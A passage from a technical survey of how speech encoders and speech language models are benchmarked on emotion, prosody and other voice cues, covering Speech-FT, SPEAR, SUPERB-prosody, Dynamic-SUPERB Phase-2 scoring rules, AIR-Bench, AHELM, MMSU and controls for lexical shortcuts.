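All of these correlations compare encoders that differ in many ways at once, so an experiment that changes one encoder gives stronger evidence about cause and effect. In *Speech-FT*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned HuBERT Base on one task and then ran SUPERB tests on the result.

1. Attach a prediction head for the fine-tuning task, and train only the head for the first 10% of the training steps.
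2. Train the head and the encoder together, except for the encoder's first module, which picks up basic sound patterns and stays fixed.
3. Throw the head away.
4. Optionally, merge the new encoder with the original by averaging their weights, θ = 0.75 × θ_original + 0.25 × θ_fine-tuned.
5. Freeze the encoder and train new SUPERB heads for phoneme recognition, speaker identification, emotion recognition and slot filling.

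In the table, the first figure in each cell is the result of fine-tuning alone and the second is the result after merging.

| Fine-tuning task | Phone error rate (%) | Speaker identification (%) | Emotion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original HuBERT Base) | 5.17 | 81.86 | 64.99 |
| Phoneme recognition, audiobooks | 2.21 / 2.99 | 75.60 / 81.95 | 63.14 / 65.79 |
| Transcription, audiobooks | 5.35 / 3.93 | 72.14 / 82.79 | 63.82 / 66.38 |
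| Transcription, TED talks | 5.22 / 3.94 | 79.89 / 84.11 | 65.38 / 67.78 |
| Speaker identification, VoxCeleb1 | 29.08 / 6.91 | 87.75 / 88.80 | 60.29 / 66.03 |
| Emotion, CREMA-D | 6.62 / 5.02 | 81.48 / 83.36 | 64.69 / 65.59 |

Fine-tuning on phonemes more than halved the phone error rate, but speaker identification fell by six points and emotion recognition by almost two. This deliberately reproduced the data2vec pattern in a single encoder. Better recognition of speech sounds does not improve emotion recognition and can make it worse.

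Fine-tuning on speaker identification raised the score on that task by six points but lowered the emotion score by nearly five, the largest emotion loss in the table. This matters for MiniSUPERB because the smallest version's only measure of anything beyond the words is speaker identification. Speaker identification and emotion scores happen to put the four large encoders above in the same order, but the experiment shows that an encoder can gain on one task while losing on the other.

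After merging, which averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, every encoder in the table scored at least slightly higher on emotion than the original, and most also improved on phonemes. The smallest emotion gains, of less than a point, could easily be noise. The largest, 2.8 points, came from fine-tuning on transcribed TED talks and then merging, which brought HuBERT Base level with HuBERT Large at 67.62%. So transcription training helps emotion scores if the encoder keeps most of what it learned in pretraining. Speech-FT suggests that transcription teaches patterns of sound and timing that other tasks can use.

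The type of recording may also matter. Training on transcription of TED talks helped emotion recognition more than training on transcription of audiobooks, with or without merging, and speakers at a public event probably vary their voices more than audiobook readers do. But the audiobook run was also four times as long, at 200,000 steps against 50,000, so it may have overwritten more of the original encoder. Transcribing TED talks also helped more than training on CREMA-D, an emotion corpus, but CREMA-D supplied only about 6.5 hours of actors repeating a few sentences, against 100 hours of talks.

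One result in the paper should not count as evidence about emotion. The highest SUPERB score, 1,010 on the four tasks, belongs to an encoder that the team fine-tuned on emotion labels from IEMOCAP, which SUPERB also uses for its emotion test. The encoder's emotion accuracy was 85.95%, and 90.07% before merging. The fine-tuning used four of the corpus's five sessions, and SUPERB's five-fold test covers all five, so most of the test recordings and their labels were already in the encoder's training data. The emotion task accounts for essentially all of its 140-point lead over the original HuBERT Base. Testers who see an unusually high SUPERB score should check whether the encoder was trained on any of the test corpora.

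Applying the same method to WavLM Base+, by fine-tuning it on TED talks and merging, raised its ten-task score from 947 to 951. Phone error rate improved from 3.94% to 3.42% and emotion from 68.67% to 69.02%, but the encoder got slightly worse at all three speaker tasks. A security company using WavLM Base+ to verify callers would therefore have done better with the original model, despite its lower score.

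### SPEAR and the pretraining target

In the strongest recent result on SUPERB, by contrast, transcription and emotion recognition improved together. *SPEAR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of encoders that learn from an existing one. In the speech-only version, the teacher is WavLM Large. A quantiser turns each of its vectors into a tuple of 16 tokens, and the new encoder learns to predict these tokens from a recording with parts hidden. A second version adds a teacher that specialises in music and environmental sounds. SPEAR beat WavLM Large, the previous leader, on 12 of SUPERB's 15 tasks.

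| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Word error rate (%) | Speaker identification (%) | Speaker verification, equal error rate (%) | Emotion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM Base+ | 95 | 3.92 | 89.4 | 4.07 | 68.7 |
| WavLM Large | 317 | 3.44 | 95.5 | 3.77 | 70.6 |
| SPEAR Large, speech only | 327 | 3.24 | 95.6 | 3.14 | 72.1 |
| SPEAR XLarge, speech and other audio | 600 | 3.15 | 96.3 | 2.86 | 73.3 |
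| Dasheng 1.2B | 1,200 | 13.8 | 92.4 | Not reported | 68.7 |
| BEATs | 90 | 36.4 | 57.1 | Not reported | 64.5 |

The team attributes the gains on speakers and emotion to its finer prediction targets. HuBERT and WavLM learn to predict which cluster of similar sounds a hidden moment of speech belongs to. A single cluster label can identify the sound as an "ah" but has little room for how the speaker said it. Sixteen tokens, each chosen from its own set of codes, allow vastly more possible targets and can also capture pitch and voice quality. In the team's own comparisons, these targets beat cluster labels most clearly on speaker identification and emotion. How an encoder handles the voice thus depends partly on its pretraining targets, and a transcription score reveals little about them.

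The emotion gain is modest. SPEAR Large leads WavLM Large by 1.5 points, with a similar number of parameters and similar training data, but WavLM Large's own score differs by 1.7 points between this paper (70.6%) and the 2024 SUPERB paper (68.87%). The XLarge version's lead of 2.7 points is more convincing, although it has almost twice as many parameters as WavLM Large and trained on about twice as much audio.

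The paper lists both transcription and emotion scores for 12 encoders, and the rank correlation between them is 0.94. Among the seven with a word error rate below 4%, it is still 0.89, whereas the relation did not hold up within a narrow range among the nine older encoders. This is probably because the seven are closely related. Five are SPEAR encoders, and the other two are from the WavLM family that supplied the teacher. They differ mainly in size and training data, and scale tends to improve every task.

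Outside the family, the relation is loose. Dasheng 1.2B, which was trained to reconstruct hidden parts of speech and general audio, makes more than three times as many word errors as WavLM Base+ but matches it exactly on emotion. BEATs, an encoder for general audio, transcribes worse than the plain spectrogram did in the 2021 results, yet its 64.5% on emotion is close to HuBERT Base's 64.92%. An encoder evidently does not need to transcribe well to recognise four acted emotions.

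This suggests that, between two sizes of the same encoder, the one that transcribes better is likely to score better on emotion too. Between encoders with different pretraining methods, a transcription score is a poor guide to emotion scores, so a direct emotion test is worthwhile. This rule holds only for SUPERB's linear heads, since the smaller version did better in most cases with the larger head used by Zaiem and colleagues.

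### SUPERB-prosody

Emotion is only one of the things a voice conveys, and a correlation with emotion scores does not cover the rest. Lin, Feng and colleagues built *SUPERB-prosody* in 2022 to find out whether encoders also capture prosody that signals intent and attitude. They froze 15 self-supervised encoders and trained linear heads, as SUPERB does, on three classification tasks:

- Sentiment: how positive or negative an utterance is, from video recordings in the CMU-MOSEI corpus, with either two or seven classes.
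- Sarcasm: whether an utterance in the MUStARD corpus is sarcastic.
- Persuasiveness: whether a speaker's presentation in the POM corpus is likely to convince people.

They added two tests that need no human labels. In the first, a linear head had to recover the recording's pitch and energy at each moment from the encoder's vectors. In the second, it had to predict pitch and energy 0.12 to 1 second ahead, using only the sound up to the current moment.

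Every classification task had a text-only baseline, a language model that Lin, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on correct transcripts. This makes the suite more informative than SUPERB, which has no such baseline for emotion. On sarcasm, every encoder and even the spectrogram beat the baseline, so the voice mattered. Only about a third of the encoders beat it on sentiment, and only APC, VQ-APC, vq-wav2vec and HuBERT equalled or beat it on persuasiveness. On two of the three "prosody-intensive" tasks, most encoders therefore did no better than a language model given only the words.

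According to the abstract, 13 of the 15 encoders beat the spectrogram on all the prosody-related tasks. But in the detailed results, Mockingjay, wav2vec and vq-wav2vec did not beat it on sarcasm, so at most 12 beat it on every task.

The persuasiveness results also suggest that transcription scores can be a poor guide to paralinguistic ones. APC, VQ-APC and vq-wav2vec rank 12th, 11th and 7th of 14 on transcription in SUPERB, but they were among the few encoders that matched the transcript on persuasiveness. The paper also tests how well encoders predict future pitch, and eight of the encoders it reports appear in SUPERB's 2021 results. Their rankings on transcription and on pitch one second ahead have a correlation of 0.88, because HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 lead on both. Among the four older encoders the correlation is 0.2, and wav2vec, the best of the four at transcription, predicts pitch worse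 than modified CPC and APC.

To test which layers help, Lin, Feng and colleagues also combined the most useful layer of each encoder either with its two neighbours or with the encoder's first two layers, which hold more of the raw pitch and loudness. For sarcasm, the first layers gave higher F1 scores than the neighbours, with 72.0 against 70.0 for HuBERT Base and 70.6 against 66.3 for wav2vec 2.0 Base. For sentiment, the neighbours were slightly better in both encoders. The researchers conclude that sentiment may need only the words, which fits the strong text-only baseline.

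### Separating prosody from words and speakers

*Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction* (Meza, Ferrer and Riera, 2026) argues that the SUPERB-prosody tasks also depend on the words and the speaker, so a high score cannot show that an encoder's vectors represent prosody. For example, the sarcasm task's training and test sets share speakers, so a head could do well by learning which speakers are often sarcastic, without detecting a sarcastic tone.

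Their alternative uses recordings in which several speakers say the same sentences in different ways, so that the words cannot give the answer away. One set contains 608 synthetic utterances, in which 19 voices say 16 sentences both as a question and as a statement. The second is RAVDESS, whose actors say two sentences in eight emotions. The third contains three intonation patterns, such as the rise of a yes-or-no question, from 19 speakers. Meza and colleagues then split the data in three increasingly difficult ways:

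1. New speakers: nobody in the test set appears in the training set.
2. New speakers and new sentences.
3. New speakers and a misleading link between sentence and label. If the test item is an angry "dogs are sitting by the door", the training set contains that sentence in every emotion except anger, and it contains anger only with the other sentence.

A head that relies on the words should fail the third split, because it has learned that a given sentence is never angry. WavLM and emotion2vec, an encoder fine-tuned for emotion recognition, did well on the RAVDESS splits with new speakers and with new sentences, but very poorly on the third. Feature sets that use only pitch, energy and similar measurements did worse than the encoders on the first two splits, but two of them did best on the third.

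A further test explains why. Meza and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence and the voice from WavLM's vectors in the synthetic set. It got the sentence right 100% of the time and the voice 72% of the time. With vectors from one of their own models, which receives only pitch, energy and whether the voice is sounding, accuracy was 41% for the sentence and 40% for the voice. Guessing would give about 6% and 5%. Even pitch and energy reveal something about the words, since a sentence's rhythm depends on its words.

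The third split is a deliberately harsh test. In ordinary speech, words and emotion usually agree, and a system that detects angry callers benefits from hearing the words "this is outrageous". Voice quality also helps to recognise emotion, and the pitch-and-energy models leave it out. The objection matters most when the words in use will differ from those in training, for example when a company trains a head on calls about one product and applies it to calls about another. A SUPERB emotion score does not measure that risk, because IEMOCAP's actors share scripts and SUPERB does not split the data by sentence.

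### Emphasis

Emphasis offers a cleaner way to separate voice from words, because a speaker can say the same word in the same sentence with or without it. Cassini, Hain and Ragni (2025), in *Emphasis Sensitivity in Speech Representations*, used synthetic sentences in which the emphasis falls on different words, such as "The dishonest politician who admits it?" They formed 3,732 pairs of the same word from the same voice in the same sentence, emphasised in one version and neutral in the other. For each pair, they subtracted the neutral word's vector a from the emphasised word's vector b:

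r = b − a

If an encoder represents emphasis separately from the word, r should reflect the change in delivery and contain little information about which word was spoken.

Cassini and colleagues tested this on layer 7 of wav2vec 2.0. They trained simple models to predict how much longer a word lasted when emphasised, and scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect. The difference between a word's emphasised and neutral vectors scored 0.71, against 0.60 for the neutral vectors and 0.56 for the emphasised ones. When the task was to identify the word from 546 options, the difference vectors scored 0.26 and the original vectors about 0.65. The encoder had learned to represent emphasis without emphasis labels, and in a form largely independent of the word.

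Fine-tuning for transcription made this pattern more regular. Cassini and colleagues report that the difference vectors then occupied a space up to 50% more compact than in the original encoders. Transcription training therefore does not seem to erase emphasis, possibly because emphasis changes how a word sounds, so an encoder has to account for it to recognise the word. It can damage speaker information, though. Fine-tuning HuBERT Base to transcribe audiobooks, without merging, cut its speaker identification score from 81.86% to 72.14%.

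However, a more compact pattern does not necessarily mean that a model detects emphasis more accurately. The recordings came from four synthetic American voices, and the prediction test used only duration. Human speakers also emphasise words with pitch and loudness, and they vary much more in how they do it.

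## Testing a speech language model with instructions

Unlike a prediction head, which learns its task from thousands of labelled recordings, a speech language model gets only a recording and an instruction. The tester therefore needs no training data, cross-validation folds or learning-rate search. But a low score is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed to recognise the emotion in the voice, misunderstood the instruction, or worded a correct answer in a way the scoring did not accept.

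Speech language models also differ in how they were trained before the test. In SUPERB, every encoder's head is trained on the same labelled examples. Developers of speech language models use different mixtures of public and private data, and only some models have been trained on emotion recognition. Huang and colleagues cannot even out these differences, which is one reason why Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2 has only test data. The scores show what a finished model does when asked, as a buyer needs to know, but give little indication of why one model does better than another.

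### How Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2 runs a test

1. The tester gives the model a written instruction. Each task has several wordings, so that the score does not hang on one phrase. Huang and colleagues use text because a spoken instruction would add a second voice with its own prosody.
2. The tester adds the recording. Speaker verification needs two, but of the models tested in 2024 only Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio accept several files. The other models get one file with half a second of silence between the two recordings.
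3. The model replies in its own words. The correct answers are words too, such as "happy", because the model has no built-in list of numbered classes.
4. The reply becomes a score in one of three ways, depending on the type of task.

| Type of task | Example | Treatment of the reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Naming the speaker's emotion | GPT-4o decides whether it matches the correct answer | Share of replies judged correct |
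| Regression | Rating a learner's fluency from 0 to 10 | GPT-4o converts it to a number or marks it "N/A" | The task's usual metric, adjusted for the N/A rate |
| Sequence generation | Transcription | None | The task's usual metric on the raw reply |

For classification, GPT-4o receives the instruction, the correct answer and the reply, but not the recording. It has to explain its decision briefly and end with "YES" or "NO". If the correct answer is "happy", the reply "The speaker sounds happy" passes. "Happy or surprised" fails, because the judge's instructions forbid more answers than the question requires.

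Huang and colleagues checked several judges against human decisions on 150 replies of each kind.

| Judge | Agreement with humans, classification (%) | Agreement with humans, regression (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.7 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.7 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.3 | 39.3 |

GPT-4o and the humans disagreed on only 2 of the 150 classification replies. That is good agreement on average, but the suite has 180 tasks, so 150 replies are too few to show whether GPT-4o judges any particular task reliably.

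The team also scored every task with Llama 3.1 8B, and on some tasks its scores are far from GPT-4o's. On the core emotion task, the two judges differ by less than two points for eight of the nine systems. On emotion in the *Friends* dialogues of MELD, the cascade baseline scores 22.5% with GPT-4o as judge and 33.5% with Llama. On a task that asks about Covid-19 from the sound of a cough, the speech language model SALMONN-13B gets 0.0% from one judge and 86.4% from the other. These gaps probably come from replies that don't clearly name an option, which a lenient judge accepts and a strict one rejects. GPT-4o's scores have matched human judgments more closely, but when the gap is this large, the tester should read a sample of the replies before trusting either figure.

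### The N/A rate

Some regression replies convert easily. If a learner's pronunciation needs a mark from 0 to 10 and the model replies that the accuracy is 90%, GPT-4o turns this into 9. A reply with no usable number becomes "N/A", and the N/A rate is the share of such replies. The usual metric covers only the usable replies, so Huang and colleagues adjust it before comparing models:

adjusted score = m × (1 − N/A rate), if higher is better

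adjusted score = m / (1 − N/A rate), if lower is better

where m is the metric on the usable replies. The adjustment matters because a model can look excellent on very few answers. On SUPERB's slot-filling task, the music model Mu-LLaMA has a perfect F1 score of 1 for the type of detail it extracts, but 99% of its replies are unusable. Its adjusted score is 0.01.

In one of the prosody tasks, models rate how natural the rhythm and intonation of second-language English speakers are. Qwen-Audio-Chat's ratings have a correlation of 0.145 with human ratings, the highest of the nine systems, but 71.5% of its replies are unusable, and adjusting for these lowers the correlation to 0.041. SALMONN-7B almost always gives a number, so its correlation of 0.043 hardly changes with the adjustment, and neither model is useful for rating prosody.

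When the metric is negative, the formula gives a better score to a model with more unusable replies. LTU-AS, another speech language model, has a correlation of −0.175 on this task and an N/A rate of 94.75%. Multiplying the correlation by the share of usable replies raises the score to −0.009. If the model had the same correlation but always gave a usable reply, it would score −0.175. On tasks scored by correlation, testers should report the metric and the N/A rate separately.

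Classification has no N/A rate, so a refusal, an off-topic reply and a wrong emotion all count as errors. GAMA-IT, a model for music and general audio, scored 0.0% on the core emotion task, where guessing would have produced about 30 correct answers. This suggests that the model was not naming emotions from the list.

### The relative score

The 180 tasks have different metrics, so Huang and colleagues compare each model with a cascade of the recogniser Whisper large-v3 and the language model Llama 3.1 8B, which they call Whisper-LLaMA. The relative score for a task is the model's improvement over the cascade:

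relative score = (model − cascade) / cascade

with the sign reversed when lower is better. The score for a domain, such as paralinguistics, is the average over its tasks. The cascade scores zero everywhere by definition.

No model beat the cascade on speech recognition or spoken language understanding as a whole. Every model, including the two music models, beat it on the speaker and paralinguistic domains. This is partly expected, since a transcript discards the voice. But the music models did as well as models built for speech, which Huang and colleagues call surprising. The per-task accuracies explain this result. The last row of the table applies the formula to all 11 paralinguistic tasks.

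| Task | Cascade (%) | Qwen2-Audio (%) | Relative score | GAMA-IT (%) | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, RAVDESS (core task) | 12.5 | 75.8 | +507% | 0.0 | −100% |
| Emotion, CREMA-D | 6.7 | 61.1 | +812% | 13.2 | +97% |
| Emotion, MELD | 22.5 | 36.5 | +62% | 2.5 | −89% |
| Change of emotion, RAVDESS | 0.08 | 2.96 | +3,600% | 0.04 | −50% |
| Emotion as an emoji, RAVDESS | 1.1 | 1.2 | +9% | 48.5 | +4,309% |
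| Average of all 11 tasks | | | +535% | | +452% |

GAMA-IT does worse than the cascade on seven of the 11 tasks, yet its average is close to Qwen2-Audio's. Nearly all of GAMA-IT's average comes from the emoji task, on which the cascade gets 1.1%. GAMA-IT's result there is doubtful, because its score falls from 48.5% to 5.0% with the Llama judge. About 60% of Qwen2-Audio's average also comes from one task, detecting changes of emotion, on which the model is right 3% of the time.

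The speaker domain has the same problem. The cascade identifies the speaker's gender 1.0% of the time, far below chance, probably because the language model replies that a transcript does not reveal it. Mu-LLaMA gets 51.0%, which is about chance, but its score relative to the cascade is +5,000%.

Huang and colleagues leave out tasks on which a model has an N/A rate of 100%. They also leave out tasks on which the cascade scores exactly zero, because the relative score formula would divide by zero. Under this second rule, a task can dominate the average if the cascade gets two answers right in several thousand, but is dropped if it gets none right. The rule removes mostly music and sound tasks here, but in a suite with more tasks that depend purely on the voice, it could remove the ones that matter most.

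Metrics without an upper limit also distort results. When asked how many speech sounds a recording contains, WavLLM sometimes answers in the thousands for a recording a few seconds long, and its average error is about 46,000 sounds. This task is in the same domain as accent classification, so one such answer can outweigh all of the model's accent results. Huang and colleagues recommend that researchers report scores for each task.

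The cascade is also a weak baseline on emotion. It scores 22.5% on MELD, less than half the 51.8% that Billa reported on the same corpus for Whisper with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model of similar size. The two tests use different prompts and probably a different mix of recordings, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a relative score depends as much on how the tester set up the cascade as on the model under test.

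### Whether good transcribers recognise emotion

Huang and colleagues ran the same nine systems on adapted versions of SUPERB's tasks, so the results can be checked in the same way as those for encoders. The core emotion task uses RAVDESS, and its scores are all multiples of 1/240, so the test probably has 240 recordings. Five of the nine systems score between 12.1% and 12.9%, close to one in eight, which is consistent with chance on a task that keeps all eight emotions in the corpus. The table also includes two other emotion tasks from the suite.

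| System | Word error rate (%) | Emotion, RAVDESS (%) | Emotion, CREMA-D (%) | Emotion, MELD (%) | Speaker verification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-13B | 2.8 | 12.5 | 18.1 | 9.5 | 51.0 |
| WavLLM | 6.9 | 12.1 | 25.6 | 40.5 | 49.0 |
| SALMONN-7B | 15.1 | 12.1 | 18.8 | 19.0 | 45.0 |
| Whisper-LLaMA (cascade) | 34.0 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 22.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 36.7 | 75.8 | 61.1 | 36.5 | 51.0 |
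| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 69.4 | 70.4 | 62.5 | 43.5 | 49.0 |
| LTU-AS | 96.3 | 25.8 | 9.3 | 14.5 | 44.0 |
| Mu-LLaMA | 103.7 | 12.9 | 12.4 | 0.5 | 44.0 |
| GAMA-IT | 116.7 | 0.0 | 13.2 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| ρ with transcription | | −0.15 | 0.27 | 0.40 | |

Of the nine systems, SALMONN-13B transcribes speech most accurately, with a word error rate of 2.8%, but it does no better than guessing on the core emotion task. Qwen2-Audio's word error rate is 13 times as high, yet it recognises the emotion three times out of four. The correlation between transcription and emotion recognition performance across the nine systems is −0.15, compared with 0.84 for the 14 encoders in SUPERB.

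Nine systems, like the nine weaker encoders, are too few to interpret even a larger correlation. The values −0.15, 0.27 and 0.40 are all compatible with no relation and with a moderate one. Much of the emotion ranking is also arbitrary, because the five systems at the guessing level differ by only one or two recordings. If they count as tied, ρ moves from −0.15 to 0.04.

Results are worse still on speaker verification, a yes-or-no task on which all nine systems score between 44% and 51%. This is a floor effect, in which nearly every model is guessing, so the ranking contains no information about ability and there is nothing to correlate. Encoders with trained heads rarely score this low, because even a poor encoder gives the head something to learn from.

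The word error rates can include words that are not part of the transcript. Huang and colleagues score raw replies in sequence generation, because they found it too difficult to separate a transcript from the text around it. *AHELM*, a suite described below, reports that Qwen2-Audio answers a request for a bare transcript with "The speech is in English, saying" followed by the correct words. On a sentence of 20 words, those six extra words produce an error rate of 30%. The cascade uses a dedicated recogniser, yet its error rate is 34.0% on clearly read English audiobooks and only 10.9% on Spanish recordings from volunteers, so most of the English errors are probably words that the language model added.

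Some models may transcribe accurately but score badly because they add introductions to their transcripts. If the two Qwen models were actually the best transcribers of the nine, the correlation with the core emotion task would rise to 0.52. Anyone who repeats this comparison should remove the introductions first, or the error rate will reflect how well a model follows instructions as well as how accurately it recognizes speech.

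Training explains much of the remaining contrast with encoders. In emotion recognition on RAVDESS and CREMA-D, the two Qwen models score 61% to 76%, and no other system exceeds 26%. This gap suggests that Qwen's developers trained their models on the task and the other developers did not. Similarly, only the SALMONN family recognises phonemes, with an error rate of about 25% compared with about 100% for every other system. Huang and colleagues attribute this to explicit training on that task.

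A head can pick up whatever information an encoder's vectors contain, but a speech language model also has to learn to use that information in its answers, and its developers choose its training tasks. The comparison by Koduru and colleagues showed how much information can be lost at this step. Most developers also train transcription first, so a low word error rate is weak evidence that they trained other abilities.

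The correlation is highest on MELD, where the words help most. The cascade ranks fourth on MELD, ahead of five systems that have access to the voice. On RAVDESS, it can do no better than chance because the sentences are the same in every emotion. A model can therefore score higher on MELD by transcribing well, without using the voice to judge emotion.

### Other suites and their scoring rules

Suites for speech language models also differ in how strictly they treat the form of an answer. *AIR-Bench* (Yang, Xu et al., 2024) compared two ways of scoring multiple-choice questions. Exact matching, which looks for a reply such as "B" or "B)", found a usable choice in only 30.7% of replies from Qwen-Audio-Chat and 48.2% from the related Qwen-Audio Turbo, because both models often answer in full sentences. When GPT-4 matched each reply to the closest option, every reply was usable, and these two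 models took the top two places.

AIR-Bench's GPT-4 judge agreed with human testers on 98.2% of 400 questions, about the same as GPT-4o in Dynamic-SUPERB. AIR-Bench assigns a reply with no recognisable choice to one of the options, so a model that rambles still gets some questions right by luck, while Dynamic-SUPERB counts such a reply as wrong. The early model SpeechGPT never produced a recognisable choice by exact matching but still scored 34.3% on AIR-Bench's speech questions, whereas GAMA-IT scored 0.0% on Dynamic-SUPERB's core emotion task. The same behaviour can therefore lead to a score near the guessing rate in AIR-Bench and near zero in Dynamic-SUPERB.

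*AHELM* (2025) scores emotion answers by exact match. The prompt asks for one word, but Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes adds an explanation, so a model can lose points for an answer that a person would accept. Strict scoring makes sense when a program will read the output, for example to route angry callers, and lenient scoring makes sense when a person will read it.

### Scores for words and voice on the same models

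The following three suites tested models from 2023 to mid-2025. Those models' accuracies are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the suites show how closely general scores agreed with paralinguistic ones.

The multiple-choice part of AIR-Bench has nine speech tasks, three of which cover emotion, age and gender. Most questions in its open-ended part can be answered from the words alone. A cascade of Whisper and GPT-4 ranked third of nine systems on the multiple-choice speech tasks, with 53.6%, and first on the open-ended ones. The rank correlation between the two parts is 0.80.

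That figure is less encouraging than it looks. The multiple-choice score mixes the three paralinguistic tasks with others that depend on the words, such as identifying intent, so a cascade can do well on it. The nine systems also range from models that could barely answer a question to a strong commercial language model, and, as with the encoders, such a wide range raises any correlation.

*AHELM* tested 14 audio-language models and three cascades on ten aspects, including emotion detection. It ranked them by mean win rate, the probability that a system beats a randomly chosen other system on the same task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first both overall (0.803) and on emotion (0.781).

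Four systems tie for second on emotion, including a cascade of GPT-4o Transcribe and GPT-4o in which GPT-4o receives no information about the voice. The emotion score averages two datasets, MELD and MUStARD. The cascades did best on MELD but were in the lower half on MUStARD, where the task is to detect sarcasm in comedy shows. The suite's designers looked through the recordings and concluded that MELD's emotions can often be inferred from the words, while detecting sarcasm requires prosody and a sense of who is speaking to whom. The MUStARD score is therefore a better guide than the average for choosing a model to hear tone of voice.

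A win rate also doesn't measure the size of each win. A model that beats its rivals by half a point on MELD gets the same credit as one that beats them by 20 points. When two models are close, the accuracies for each dataset are more useful than the ranking.

The most informative table is in *MMSU* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which scored 22 models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions and reported results for words and voice separately. Perception questions ask what is in the recording, and reasoning questions require an inference from it. Both kinds cover meaning (semantics), sound patterns such as stress and intonation (phonology), and paralinguistic information, which here means speaker traits, speaker identity and speaking style, including emotion. The perception questions include 1,010 on paralinguistic information, each with four options.

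Human listeners answered 92.9% of these questions correctly, while the best model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, answered 39.4% correctly. Always choosing the most frequent option gives 27.8%, and half of the 22 models did no better than that. This test therefore also has a floor effect, but its larger number of questions makes the ranking of the better models more reliable. The margin of error is about ±3 points for a score of 39%.

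The published scores give the following rank correlations.

| Scores compared | Models | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic and paralinguistic perception | All 22 | 0.49 |
| Semantic and paralinguistic perception | 21, without GPT-4o Audio | 0.66 |
| Semantic and paralinguistic perception | The 11 best on semantic perception | −0.22 |
| Semantic and paralinguistic perception | The same group without GPT-4o Audio | 0.04 |
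| Semantic and paralinguistic reasoning | All 22 | 0.68 |
| Overall average and paralinguistic perception | All 22 | 0.71 |
| Overall average and paralinguistic perception | The ten best overall | 0.52 |

GPT-4o Audio has the best semantic perception score of the 22 models, 59.7%, but scores 21.4% on paralinguistic perception, which is worse than guessing. This is partly because it tends to refuse questions about the speaker, such as their gender or identity. Refusals cannot fully explain the low score, since Wang and colleagues also found the model weak on emotion and intonation. Leaving it out raises the correlation from 0.49 to 0.66.

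The pattern is otherwise the same as among encoders. Across all models the correlation is moderate, because weak models are weak at everything. It disappears among the models that understand words best, whether or not GPT-4o Audio is included. With 11 models, chance would produce a correlation beyond ±0.6 about one time in twenty, so the −0.22 is no evidence that understanding words harms the perception of voice, but it is good evidence that the semantic score helps little in choosing among the leading models.

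The overall average is a better guide to how models handle the voice, partly because paralinguistic questions make up 27% of it, a much larger share than emotion has in SUPERB. But the correlation drops to 0.52 for the ten models that a buyer would consider first.

Words and voice are more closely related in the reasoning questions, at 0.68, and most models score higher on these questions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gets 48.4% on paralinguistic reasoning and 39.4% on paralinguistic perception. Human listeners, by contrast, do slightly worse on reasoning. Questions that require an inference about emotion let a model make more use of context and wording, which may be why they behave more like questions about meaning.

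A buyer who goes by the average can also choose the wrong model. Gemini 1.5 Pro has the highest overall score, 60.7%. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, scores almost four points lower overall but eight points higher on paralinguistic perception (39.2% to 31.2%), a gap too large to be a sampling error.

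## Checking whether the model hears the voice or reads the words

A speech language model that answers "angry" to "I'm furious with you" may have relied only on the word "furious". This lexical shortcut inflates scores more when the sentences themselves reveal the emotion. In the eNTERFACE'05 corpus, actors speak sentences written to express a particular emotion. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 only the transcripts of these sentences, and it chose the correct one of six emotions 82% of the time.

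The shortcut works even without emotional words. Jing and Laban also trained a simple classifier on the written sentences of each corpus. It reached a macro-F1 of 1.00 on eNTERFACE'05, because the actors share a small fixed set of sentences that reveal the emotion, but only 0.27 on MELD, the corpus of *Friends* dialogue.

Four controls help to detect the shortcut. The first needs no new recordings, so it makes sense to start there.

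| Control | What the model receives | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript-only run | The words without the recording | How high a score the words alone can earn |
| Neutral sentences in varied tones | The same plain sentence, spoken in several emotions | Whether the model can use the voice when the words are no help |
| Voice and words in conflict | For example, praise in an angry voice | Which of the two the model follows |
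| Sounds without words | Laughs, sighs and gasps | Whether the model recognises emotion with no words at all |

### The transcript-only run

The tester repeats the test with transcripts instead of recordings, keeping the model, questions and answer options the same. If the score barely changes, the test does not require the voice. Jing and Laban used a close variant, comparing the transcript alone with the transcript plus the recording. They ran it with a minimal prompt and with a longer one that described each emotion.

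| Corpus and prompt | Transcript (%) | Transcript and recording (%) |
|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE'05, minimal | 84.7 | 87.3 |
| eNTERFACE'05, longer | 81.4 | 90.7 |
| MELD, minimal | 59.7 | 58.0 |
| MELD, longer | 60.6 | 54.0 |

On MELD, the recording lowered accuracy with both prompts, so gpt-audio-1.5's score of 58% is not evidence that it uses the voice. The comparison leaves out 536 of MELD's 2,610 test utterances, such as "Okay.", because none of their words appear in the emotion lexicon that Jing and Laban used. The voice probably matters most in these short utterances, so it may contribute more on the full test set.

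The transcript-only run should use the model under test. The text-only baselines in SUPERB-prosody and the cascade in Dynamic-SUPERB use a different model, so a gap in scores may come from the missing voice or from the change of model. Jing and Laban tested the effect of changing the model by giving the same transcripts to gpt-5.2, which takes only text. Its accuracy was within 1.5 points of gpt-audio-1.5's on every corpus, but the two made different errors. On eNTERFACE'05, gpt-audio-1.5 made fewer errors when the words conflicted with the voice, while gpt-5.2 showed no clear difference.

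A model may also handle text better than speech, whatever the voice conveys. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, therefore had a text-to-speech system read each transcript aloud, once in a female and once in a male voice. These readings keep the words and replace the original voice. The researchers then computed two "recording gains":

S = accuracy on the recording − accuracy on the synthetic reading

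H = accuracy on transcript and recording − accuracy on the transcript

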